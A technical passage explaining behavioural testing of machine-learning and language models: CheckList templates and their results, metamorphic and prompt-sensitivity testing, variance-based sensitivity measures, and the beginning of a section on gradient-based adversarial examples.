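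- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations and need no labels. Yan's change to the Titanic passenger's surname was an invariance test, and his change to the passenger's class was a directional test.

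Testers can produce many examples from a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Each pair of braces stands for a list of words, and the software generates every combination. With two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"), it produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of which should be labelled negative. Suppose a model gets all six "didn't" sentences right but labels five of the six "can't say I" sentences positive. Its failure rate is 5/12, or 42 percent, but a tester who tried only "didn't" would have found no failures.

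A language model can suggest words for the lists. For example, it suggested "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret" for the gap in "I really ___ the flight". The tester then sorts the suggestions into positive and negative.

### What CheckList found in 2019

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold as online services. The table gives some failure rates for Google's model.

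| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names of people and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

The 76.4 percent comes from the negation template. The 20.8 percent is the share of airline tweets whose label changed when the researchers swapped one place name for another. They counted a change only if the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. The 34.6 percent is the share of tweets whose sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 after they added a negative phrase. All three companies' models failed on at least 90 percent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." These results are historical and don't show how the companies' current models perform.

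Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were right on 91.5 and 93.9 percent of film-review sentences that contained a negation, so a developer who sliced the test set by negation would probably have looked no further. That slice mixed easy and hard negations, which the templates tested separately. BERT failed on 84.8 percent of the "but it wasn't" sentences. When neutral words came between the negation and the word it applied to, BERT failed on 74.0 percent of the sentences and RoBERTa on 30.2 percent.

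Changing one word list can also reveal a stereotype. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1 percent of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2 percent of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the man 4.0 percent of the time and the woman 60.5 percent.

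Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The three commercial models all correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the models weren't unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

### Whether CheckList helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for the company's sentiment model. The team already tested the model on public benchmarks and on its own examples, including a set for negation. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20. Some covered things the researchers hadn't considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation like "I wish it was good". The team reported many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt the method. The study had no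 comparison group, though, and five hours of any organised testing with expert help might have found some of the same bugs.

The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with experience of language software, eight from industry and ten from universities, had two hours to test a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six got no guidance, six got CheckList's list of capabilities, and six got both the list and the template tools. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests.

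| Group | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

These are averages per person. The group with both aids found almost three times as many bugs as the group with no guidance. Most of the improvement came with the list of capabilities, which takes a few minutes to read. Templates multiplied the number of examples but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance with six people in each group.

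The study counted a test as a "bug" if the participant rated its failures at least 3 out of 5 for severity. Another person rated the bugs separately, with nearly identical results overall. But a participant who split one weakness across three tests would be counted as finding three bugs, so the list may not have tripled the number of distinct faults people found. The evidence that it led them to try more kinds of test is clearer.

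### Recent tests of language models and agents

*AutoTestForge* (2025) reports that researchers have since adapted CheckList to hate speech, machine translation, clinical text and a range of languages. Its main criticism of CheckList is that templates take a lot of work to design, which is why some newer tools have language models write the tests. The wider field has also grown. A survey by Zheng, T. Y. Chen and colleagues found 93 studies by April 2026 that combined metamorphic testing with language models, 70 of which used metamorphic testing to test the models.

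Language models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The second question has many acceptable answers, but "Madrid" isn't one of them. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

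In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote four versions of each task, changing details such as names or the layout of a picture, and supplied the right answer for each version. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer all four versions of a task correctly four times each.

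If errors were spread evenly, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row on only 61 percent of the tasks (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because errors are concentrated in certain tasks. A developer can probably do more about such errors than about random ones.

Testers of agents have to compare results rather than texts, because an agent can book the same flight through different steps. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) checks the final state of a simulated system, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed reservation. With plain instructions, agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9 percent). When Gupta reworded the instructions, added irrelevant details and corrected requests partway through, the agents succeeded in 141 of 160 (88.1 percent). The runs covered only 20 tasks and the model is now old,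 so the exact size of the drop matters less than the method.

### False alarms

A behavioural test can fail because the tester's expectation was wrong. The relation *x*² = (−*x*)² always holds for the square function, but a tester who replaces a word with a synonym can't be sure the answer should stay the same, because few synonyms mean precisely the same thing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes such false positives as hard to avoid in tests of language.

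Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all older models, in 561,267 tests. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18 percent of cases, with a range of 0 to 80 percent depending on the relation. They examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62 percent to be real faults and about 38 percent to be false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their testing tool.

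The most common cause of false alarms was altering the input too much or too little. A routine for adding spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and a different answer to that is not really a fault. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers, which sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. It could also treat "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, though both are correct.

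Repeating a test doesn't remove these false alarms, because a garbled input, like the question about Chile, is the same on every run. Cho and colleagues reran each violation nine times, and 28 percent failed all ten runs. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46 percent of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input failed every time, compared with 21 percent of the real faults. Somebody has to read a sample of the altered inputs before trusting the failure rate.

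Other studies found similar problems. In *AEON* (2022), 44 percent of 500 generated language tests that seemed to expose an error were false alarms. A study of tools that look for defects in code, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that many published changes meant to preserve a program's behaviour altered it.

Some of CheckList's test cases are doubtful too. Adding "You are brilliant" to a tweet is supposed to raise its sentiment, but the sentence reads as sarcasm after a complaint about a lost bag. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues give "negative" as the correct label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." This is probably a misprint, but a tester who copied it would count a correct answer as a failure.

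Careful checking reduces the problem, but much of the material has to be discarded. Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of 251 groups of tasks after an audit found ambiguous questions, versions that changed the task, wrong reference answers and grading problems. Another model later reviewed the answers marked wrong on the remaining tasks and flagged only 3 percent as possibly correct.

Whether a change is harmless can also depend on the case. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) examines treatment decisions when the patient's gender is swapped or missing. It excludes conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but gender affects the likelihood of many other conditions, so a doctor might reasonably give different advice. One solution is to have people judge the same altered cases. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), clinicians were right on 83.5 percent of triage decisions on average when the description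 left out the patient's gender. GPT-4o was right on 82.8 percent, so its seemingly high error rate was close to theirs.

### Faults that the relations miss

A model can satisfy a relation by being wrong in the same way twice, like the program that doubles every sine. Cho and colleagues could measure this because their data came with labels. The model's answer to the original input was wrong in about 37 percent of the tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the outputs still satisfied the relation. In about 11 percent of all tests, the original answer was right but the outputs violated the relation. Some of these were false alarms, but the rest were faults that a test on the original, labelled inputs couldn't have found.

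Stability is a poor substitute for correctness. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 19 science and maths problems in several wordings. They scored each answer by how similar its text was to a reference solution, and counted a case as stable when rewording barely changed the score. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was stable in 79.6 percent of cases but had an average score of 0.51, while Hermes-4-70B was stable in only 50.7 percent and averaged 0.67. These scores are only a rough guide to correctness, since a solution with one wrong digit can look almost identical to the right one.

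### What a failure rate on templates means

The failure rate on a template depends on which words the tester puts in the lists. In the example with 12 sentences, it was 42 percent. If the tester added two more phrases that the same model misread as often as "can't say I", it would rise to 15 of 24, or about 63 percent. Without "can't say I", it would be zero. Google's 76.4 percent therefore doesn't mean that its model misread three quarters of the negated sentences that customers sent, let alone three quarters of all sentences.

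To estimate errors in use, a team also needs to know how often people write such sentences. If 2 percent of the sentences a service receives fit the template, and the model fails on 76.4 percent of them, those failures add about 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate. The team can get the 2 percent from the service's logs, but it will find it harder to learn whether the model does equally badly on what people really write, which is messier than a template but often contains more clues. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), a study of how added sentences affect a model's choice of pronouns, leaves open whether failures on its artificial sentences carry over to real language.

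Testers can reduce this problem by applying invariance and directional tests to real messages. The 2019 place-name swaps used real airline tweets, so the 20.8 percent failure rate is closer to the rate in use than the 76.4 percent. Some testers also raise failure rates deliberately. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of several models had failed, because tasks that every model always gets right do not help tell the models apart.

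Behavioural tests are meant to reveal faults, not to estimate how often they occur, and Ribeiro and colleagues presented CheckList as an addition to benchmarks. Like a unit test, a behavioural test can be useful even if its input is rare, as long as the expectation behind it is valid. A model that labels "The food is not poor" negative has a fault, even if customers seldom write that sentence. But a team with 30 failing tests still has to choose what to repair first. For that it needs to know how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does, which error analysis tries to estimate.

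The rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same sentences. If failures on a negation template fall from 76 to 20 percent, the new version handles those sentences better, but it may not be better at negation in general, especially if the developers trained it on examples from the same template. It therefore makes sense to reserve some templates for testing.

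## Sensitivity testing of model outputs

In sensitivity testing, a developer measures how much a model's output changes and identifies the cause, whereas an invariance test gives only a pass or a fail. Two versions of an assistant might both fail an invariance test because they sometimes change their answer when a user rewords a question. If one does so on 1 question in 200 and the other on 1 in 5, the developer would treat them very differently. Measuring sensitivity also helps the developer trace a poor score to its source, such as hard questions, a badly worded prompt or an unlucky run.

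### Models with numerical inputs

The basic methods come from science and engineering, where people use them to find which inputs most affect a simulation's output. They work on any model that takes numbers as input and returns a number.

The simplest method is to change one input at a time and hold the others fixed. With Jordan's house-price model, a tester could take a single house, vary its floor area from 40 to 200 square metres and plot the predicted prices. The plot is easy to read but describes only that house. The results also depend on the starting values. If a model computes *Y* = *X*₁·*X*₂ and both inputs start at zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so neither seems to matter. If both start at 1, changing either one changes the output. The Morris method reduces this problem by making one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points. Testers usually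 average the absolute values of the effects, because increases and decreases would otherwise cancel out.

Partial dependence averages over a whole data set instead. For feature *j* at the value *v*, it is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\,x_{i,-j})$$

Here *f* is the model, *n* is the number of examples and *x*ᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for all the features of example *i* except *j*. To get the value for 100 square metres, the tester sets every house's floor area to 100, keeps its other features unchanged and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other floor areas gives a curve. For Jordan's model the curve would probably slope downwards, a clear sign of a problem. But an average can hide opposite effects. If extra space raises the predicted price in one city and lowers it in another, the curve may be flat. The method also creates unrealistic houses, such as a 30-square-metre one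 with six bedrooms, and the model's predictions for those may be meaningless.

Variance-based analysis works out how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. The first-order index of input *X*ᵢ, also called a Sobol' index, is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The tester computes the numerator by fixing *X*ᵢ at some value, averaging the output over all the other inputs, and measuring how much this average varies across values of *X*ᵢ.

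Suppose a model is *Y* = 2*X*₁ + *X*₂, where the inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1. For a fixed *X*₁, the average output is 2*X*₁ plus a constant, and this average has a variance of 4 as *X*₁ varies. For a fixed *X*₂, the average output is *X*₂ plus a constant, and its variance is 1 as *X*₂ varies. The output's total variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so *S*₁ is 4/5 = 0.8 and *S*₂ is 1/5 = 0.2. They add up to 1 because the inputs don't interact.

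Now take *Y* = *X*₁·*X*₂, where both inputs also have a mean of zero. With *X*₁ fixed, the average output is *X*₁ times the mean of *X*₂, which is zero for every value of *X*₁. So *S*₁ is 0, and by the same argument *S*₂ is 0, even though the output depends completely on both inputs. All of its variation comes from their interaction. The total-effect index detects this. The tester fixes every input except *X*ᵢ and measures how much the output still varies on average:

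$$S_{Ti}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

For the product, both total-effect indices are 1. For the sum, they are still 0.8 and 0.2.

The indices depend on both the model and how widely the inputs vary. If *X*₂ in the sum had a variance of 4, both first-order indices would be 0.5. A tester who chooses unrealistic ranges can therefore get a misleading ranking.

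### Flip rate and spread

To test a language model's sensitivity, testers usually change the text of the prompt, and they use two main measures. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's answer changes when the tester changes the wording. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines the spread as the model's best score minus its worst on the same questions across different but equivalent prompts.

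A model can have a high flip rate even when its accuracy has no spread across wordings. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right with each of two wordings, but switching from the first to the second turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. The spread is zero and the flip rate is 20 percent. A person asking a single question would care about these flips, even if someone comparing average scores might not.

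The spread and the share of questions whose answers flip at least once can rise but not fall as the tester adds wordings, so results from 10 wordings aren't comparable with results from 300.

### Separating wording from luck

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose it answers each question in a test set correctly 80 percent of the time, whatever the wording. If a tester runs each question once in each of two wordings, one answer will be right and the other wrong for about 32 percent of the questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The tester might blame the wording for this flip rate, even though the wording had no effect.

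Run-to-run variation differs between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions in the role of particular people, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On two questions, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini.

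To separate the two effects, a tester can use 50 questions, 10 wordings and 5 repeats, which makes 2,500 answers:

1. The tester writes 10 wordings that ask for the same thing in the same answer format, and someone else checks that they do.
2. The model answers every question five times with every wording, each time in a new session.
3. The tester compares the five repeats of each combination, which differ only by luck. If *k* of the five are right, the estimated run-to-run variance is *k*(5 − *k*)/20. The tester averages this over all 500 combinations.
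4. The tester compares answers to the same question under different wordings. This flip rate minus the flip rate among identical repeats is the part due to wording.
5. The tester estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because 50 answers to one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) made the comparison in step 4 for 25 model judges, with two wordings and one repeat. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Including the repeats can change the conclusion drawn from the rewording. When DeepSeek V4 Flash rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, its rating changed in 38 percent of cases after rewording, but also in 33 percent when the prompt was identical. The remaining 5 points could be due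 to chance. The subtraction is less reliable for such a noisy judge, because its agreement is already low and rewording has less room to reduce it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where a judge's answers to identical prompts agree less than 90 percent of the time.

The same 2,500 answers also show where the variation in scores comes from. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits it into many parts, including the choice of judge. With only questions, wordings and runs, the variance of an average score is

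$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_{QW}^2}{NV}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{NVR}$$

for *N* questions, *V* wordings and *R* repeats. The four variances on top come from differences between questions, differences between wordings on average, the interaction of question and wording, and luck. The interaction is large when a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and the four variances are 0.10, 0.002, 0.028 and 0.03. The table gives the standard error of the model's average score for four ways of collecting 2,500 answers, if the tester wants the result to hold for other questions and wordings too.

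| Questions | Wordings | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.8 points |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 4.8 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| 250 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Average differences between wordings make up only about 1 percent of the variance of a single answer, but extra questions don't reduce them. With 2,500 questions and one wording, these differences cause nearly all the remaining uncertainty. Messing shows the same effect on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. Model judges scored the same pairs of answers, and their results were averaged over three judges and five wordings. With 2,000 matches, conventional 95 percent intervals based on one judge and one wording contained that average only 78 percent of the time, because more data narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording, which could differ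 from the average.

The design with five repeats is therefore useful as a pilot for finding out how large each part is, but inefficient for measuring a final score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 16 models that each solved 99 programming problems five times. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence intervals by only 2 to 23 percent, depending on the model. New problems would have helped more, though they take more work to write and check.

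### Prompt formatting in 2023

Concern about prompt sensitivity grew after Sclar and colleagues tested seemingly trivial formatting changes, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks to test three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5. Each prompt included one or five solved examples. With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points.

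On one task with four categories, where random guessing would score 25 percent, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Across 320 formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. The largest gaps were 87.6 and 56.2 points, respectively.

Formatting also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points with a different format. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A significance test on one format accounts for the choice of questions but not for the choice of format.

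### Whether newer models are less sensitive

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how many points models lost. The table gives the loss from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and dropped words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
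|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The results for typos support Romanou and colleagues' conclusion that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones, but the results for extra characters do not. Extra characters, such as quotation marks and line breaks, lowered the scores of the two commercial models by less than 2 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 20. These figures probably overstate the typical loss, since they are for the worst change of each type and come from a single run per prompt. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in normal use.

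Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the same test on older and newer models acting as judges, and measured the effect of chance separately. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed for seven of these judges, with the three older ones first.

| Judge | Factuality, reworded | Factuality, identical | Coherence, reworded | Coherence, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6% | 0.2% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
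| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8% | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.8% | 0.4% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 26.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 4.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% | 6.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.2% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.4% | 0.8% | 16.0% | 9.8% |

On coherence, the newer judges mostly changed their ratings less than the older ones when the prompt was reworded, but more when the same prompt was repeated. The part of the change due to wording fell from 33 points for Llama 3 8B to 6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but was still 18 for Claude Opus 4.7. On factuality, the ratings from all but the smallest model were already fairly stable.

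A newer version can also be more sensitive to the wording of its instructions than the one it replaces. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compares Mistral 3.2 with its predecessor as judges of 48 proposals. The new model gave nearly all of them the same score, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Rewording the grading instructions raised the standard deviation to about 0.5, while the predecessor's fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.87.

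There is less evidence on the models of late 2026, and the results depend on the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares 262 decision prompts with reworded versions, with four runs each, and finds no statistically reliable shift in how often four models made a particular kind of choice. This is an overall rate, so changes in individual choices could have cancelled out.

Prompt wording made a large difference to scores in *AlienBench* (2026), in which models describe a creature from another planet and model judges score how novel it is. Across six wordings, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus led with the standard wording, but GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both beat it when the prompt described a living being that "evolved" on the planet. With only ten responses per wording, some of the variation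 is luck. But three of the four models scored highest when asked for an "organism", so that word may have changed the task slightly.

Models have probably become much less sensitive to the format of multiple-choice questions since 2023. The case that sensitivity has fallen is weaker for typos, ratings and open-ended writing.

Average scores can also hide remaining sensitivity to a prompt's wording, just as first-order indices miss interactions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four open models and found that one wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. The interaction between wording and example made up 54 percent of the variability on individual examples. Searching for the one best prompt can't remove that part of the variability.

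### Whether the sensitivity belongs to the models

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. In log-likelihood scoring, the program compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. If a prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of the bare options may be a poor guide to what it would have answered. Another common method searches the written answer for an exact string and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Sclar and colleagues used probabilities for the open models and matched the start of the answer for GPT-3.5, so the objection applies to their results.

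Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers by the usual rules and then with a model judge that saw the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable with the judge, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

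The problem was rigid scoring, which can be fixed without a model judge. On a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and rankings were about as stable with the program (0.96) as with the judge.

In an even simpler example from Messing, accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 percent across four wordings of the prompt, and wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the uncertainty in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran too long and the software cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the uncertainty to 70 percent.

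But Hua and colleagues' own data show that some sensitivity remains. People marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 percent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 48 percent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 14 percent even for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where average accuracy barely moved. These shares would be lower with fewer templates, but they show that a tiny spread in average accuracy doesn't mean that the answers are stable.

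The results of Bellibatlu and colleagues are harder to attribute to scoring. Their judges had to choose from a short list of labels, and almost none of the seven judges in the table gave an unreadable answer on coherence. Across all the judges whose repeated answers agreed well enough, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on coherence and by 3 to 6 points on the other three tasks. The high figure is partly explained by counting a move from 4 to 3 as a change, but agreement still fell most on coherence when the researchers reduced the scale to two values. The study's weak point is that nobody independent checked that each pair of wordings asks for the same judgment. A judge could reasonably set a different standard for "accurate" than for "factually correct".

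These results also complicate using a model judge to remove prompt sensitivity, because the judge has its own prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent judging prompts changed the majority verdict over 20 runs on 2 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 3 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. The test was small and the models are old. A judge that compares an answer with a known correct one has an easier task, which may be why Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from two different judges.

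The largest spreads in the literature therefore probably come more from scoring than from the models' knowledge. Gemma 2 is good evidence for this because only the scoring changed. It is less clear how much this explains the 2023 results, since Hua and colleagues didn't rescore the LLaMA-2 answers. The models themselves are also sensitive, but less so, and this is most visible in individual answers and in ratings.

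If a product's software reads a single letter from the model's reply, it fails when the model writes a paragraph, even if the paragraph contains the correct answer. The product's developer should count that reply as an error, but someone measuring how much chemistry the model has learned shouldn't.

### When the answer should change

A low flip rate is good only if the change to the input shouldn't affect the answer. If doctors give a drug at 10 mg per kilogram, changing the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg should raise the dose from 500 to 1,000 mg. A model that answers 500 mg both times has a flip rate of zero, but its second answer is half the correct dose, which is a dangerous error.

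Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested whether 28 models account for changes in patient details. They used prescribing rules from published guidelines to write questions about patients to whom a rule does or doesn't apply. Paired questions differ in a detail such as age or kidney function, and the models answered each question separately. Average accuracy was 63.6 percent on questions about fixed cases and 45.1 percent on questions with a changed detail. On average, the models got both questions in a pair right 20 percent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48 percent of the time.

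The models were right 57.7 percent of the time when the change meant that a warning should apply, but only 37.1 percent of the time when it meant that the warning should no longer apply. One rule is to reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol for older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute. Given a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52, the medical model Lingshu-32B first concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose. It then went back to general concerns about weak kidneys and chose tramadol as the drug that did.

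A developer can measure both kinds of sensitivity on the same questions, once with a harmless rewording and once with a change to a decisive detail. The flip rate should be close to zero for the rewording. For the decisive detail, the developer should count how often the model moves to the new correct answer, because a flip to another wrong answer is no improvement. Reading the model's explanation isn't enough, because in the tests by Hou and colleagues, explanations mentioned the changed detail in 85.6 percent of the cases where models wrongly kept a warning.

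## Adversarial search for failing inputs

In adversarial testing, a person or a program searches for inputs that make the model fail, such as a photograph with a tiny change or an unusual combination of requests. Adversarial testing is most useful for finding faults that a random sample of typical inputs would probably miss. A sensitivity test, by contrast, usually measures how a model responds on average to changes that the tester chose in advance.

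### What random tests miss

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, the chance that 1,000 independent random tests all miss the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A tester needs about 3,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

By the same arithmetic, if *n* random tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At a failure rate of 3/*n*, the chance of *n* passes in a row would be (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ, which is close to 5 percent. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be almost 0.3 percent, or nearly 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million daily requests.

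Rarer faults take more random tests to find, which is one practical reason to look for corner cases deliberately, as Greer and others at Google urged. A search can find a rare fault in far fewer tests if it is guided towards likely failures.

### The worst change within a limit

The most precise form of adversarial testing starts with an input the model handles correctly and looks for the most damaging small change. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, write one common version as

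$$\max_{\delta}\; L(h(x+\delta),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

*x* is the input, *y* its correct label, *h* the model and δ the change. *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The condition on the right defines the allowed changes. In the most common version for images, no pixel may change by more than ε. If ε is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so the tester doesn't need to relabel the changed input.

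A linear model shows why the worst change can do much more harm than a random one. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A tester may change each input by at most 0.01. To raise the score as much as possible, the tester raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so together they add 0.1.

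If the tester chooses the directions at random, most of the effects cancel out. The typical change in the score is 0.0001 × √1,000, or about 0.003. If the score is 0.05 from the point where the model's decision changes, the worst case easily reverses the decision. Random changes would need an effect about 16 times their typical size to do the same, which practically never happens.

The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the worst case grows in proportion to *n* and the effect of random changes only in proportion to √*n*. With a million inputs and the same weights and limit, the worst case would move the score by 100 and random changes would move it by about 0.1. A photograph contains many numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

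### Gradient methods

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to build a fast attack on neural networks. A network isn't linear, but its gradient shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each input number increases. The fast gradient sign method changes every number by the full limit in the direction that raises the loss:

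$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(h(x),\,y))$$

One calculation of the gradient is enough. The method is exact for a simple two-class linear classifier, but for a neural network it assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the limit. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, drops this assumption. It takes a small step, recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats, and it moves any number that has gone past the limit back to it:

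$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(h(x_t),\,y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size. The iterated form takes longer but usually finds more damaging changes.

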